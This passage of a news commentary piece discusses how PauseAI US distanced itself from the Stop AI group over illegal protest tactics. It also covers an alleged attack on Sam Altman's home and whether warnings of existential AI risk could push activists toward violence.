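PauseAI US has publicly disowned Stop AI, the halt group that Torres supported. After OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025, PauseAI US declared that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", Transformer reported. PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, but that is consistent with the statement if it happened before he started Stop AI. The two groups parted over illegal protest, not over posthumans. Any coalition that included Torres's friends in Stop AI and Elmore's members would therefore have to settle whether to use tactics such as blocking doors before discussing what should follow a ban.

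PauseAI US has practical reasons to be strict. The man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had joined Stop AI's forum and posted on the public chat server of PauseAI's global organisation. Elmore remembered him talking about a pause there "once or twice", though he reportedly posted 34 messages, according to Transformer. PauseAI condemned the attack, and Elmore said he had never completed the steps to become a member. When the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt connected the attack with PauseAI's warnings, Elmore replied that calling her a violent revolutionary could also get somebody hurt.

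That is a fair complaint about how people treat Elmore, but it doesn't answer Torres's worry that believers in imminent doom may turn to force. Transformer answers it better by noting that climate activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, and this has not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since few climate activists have told their followers that everyone could be dead within three years.
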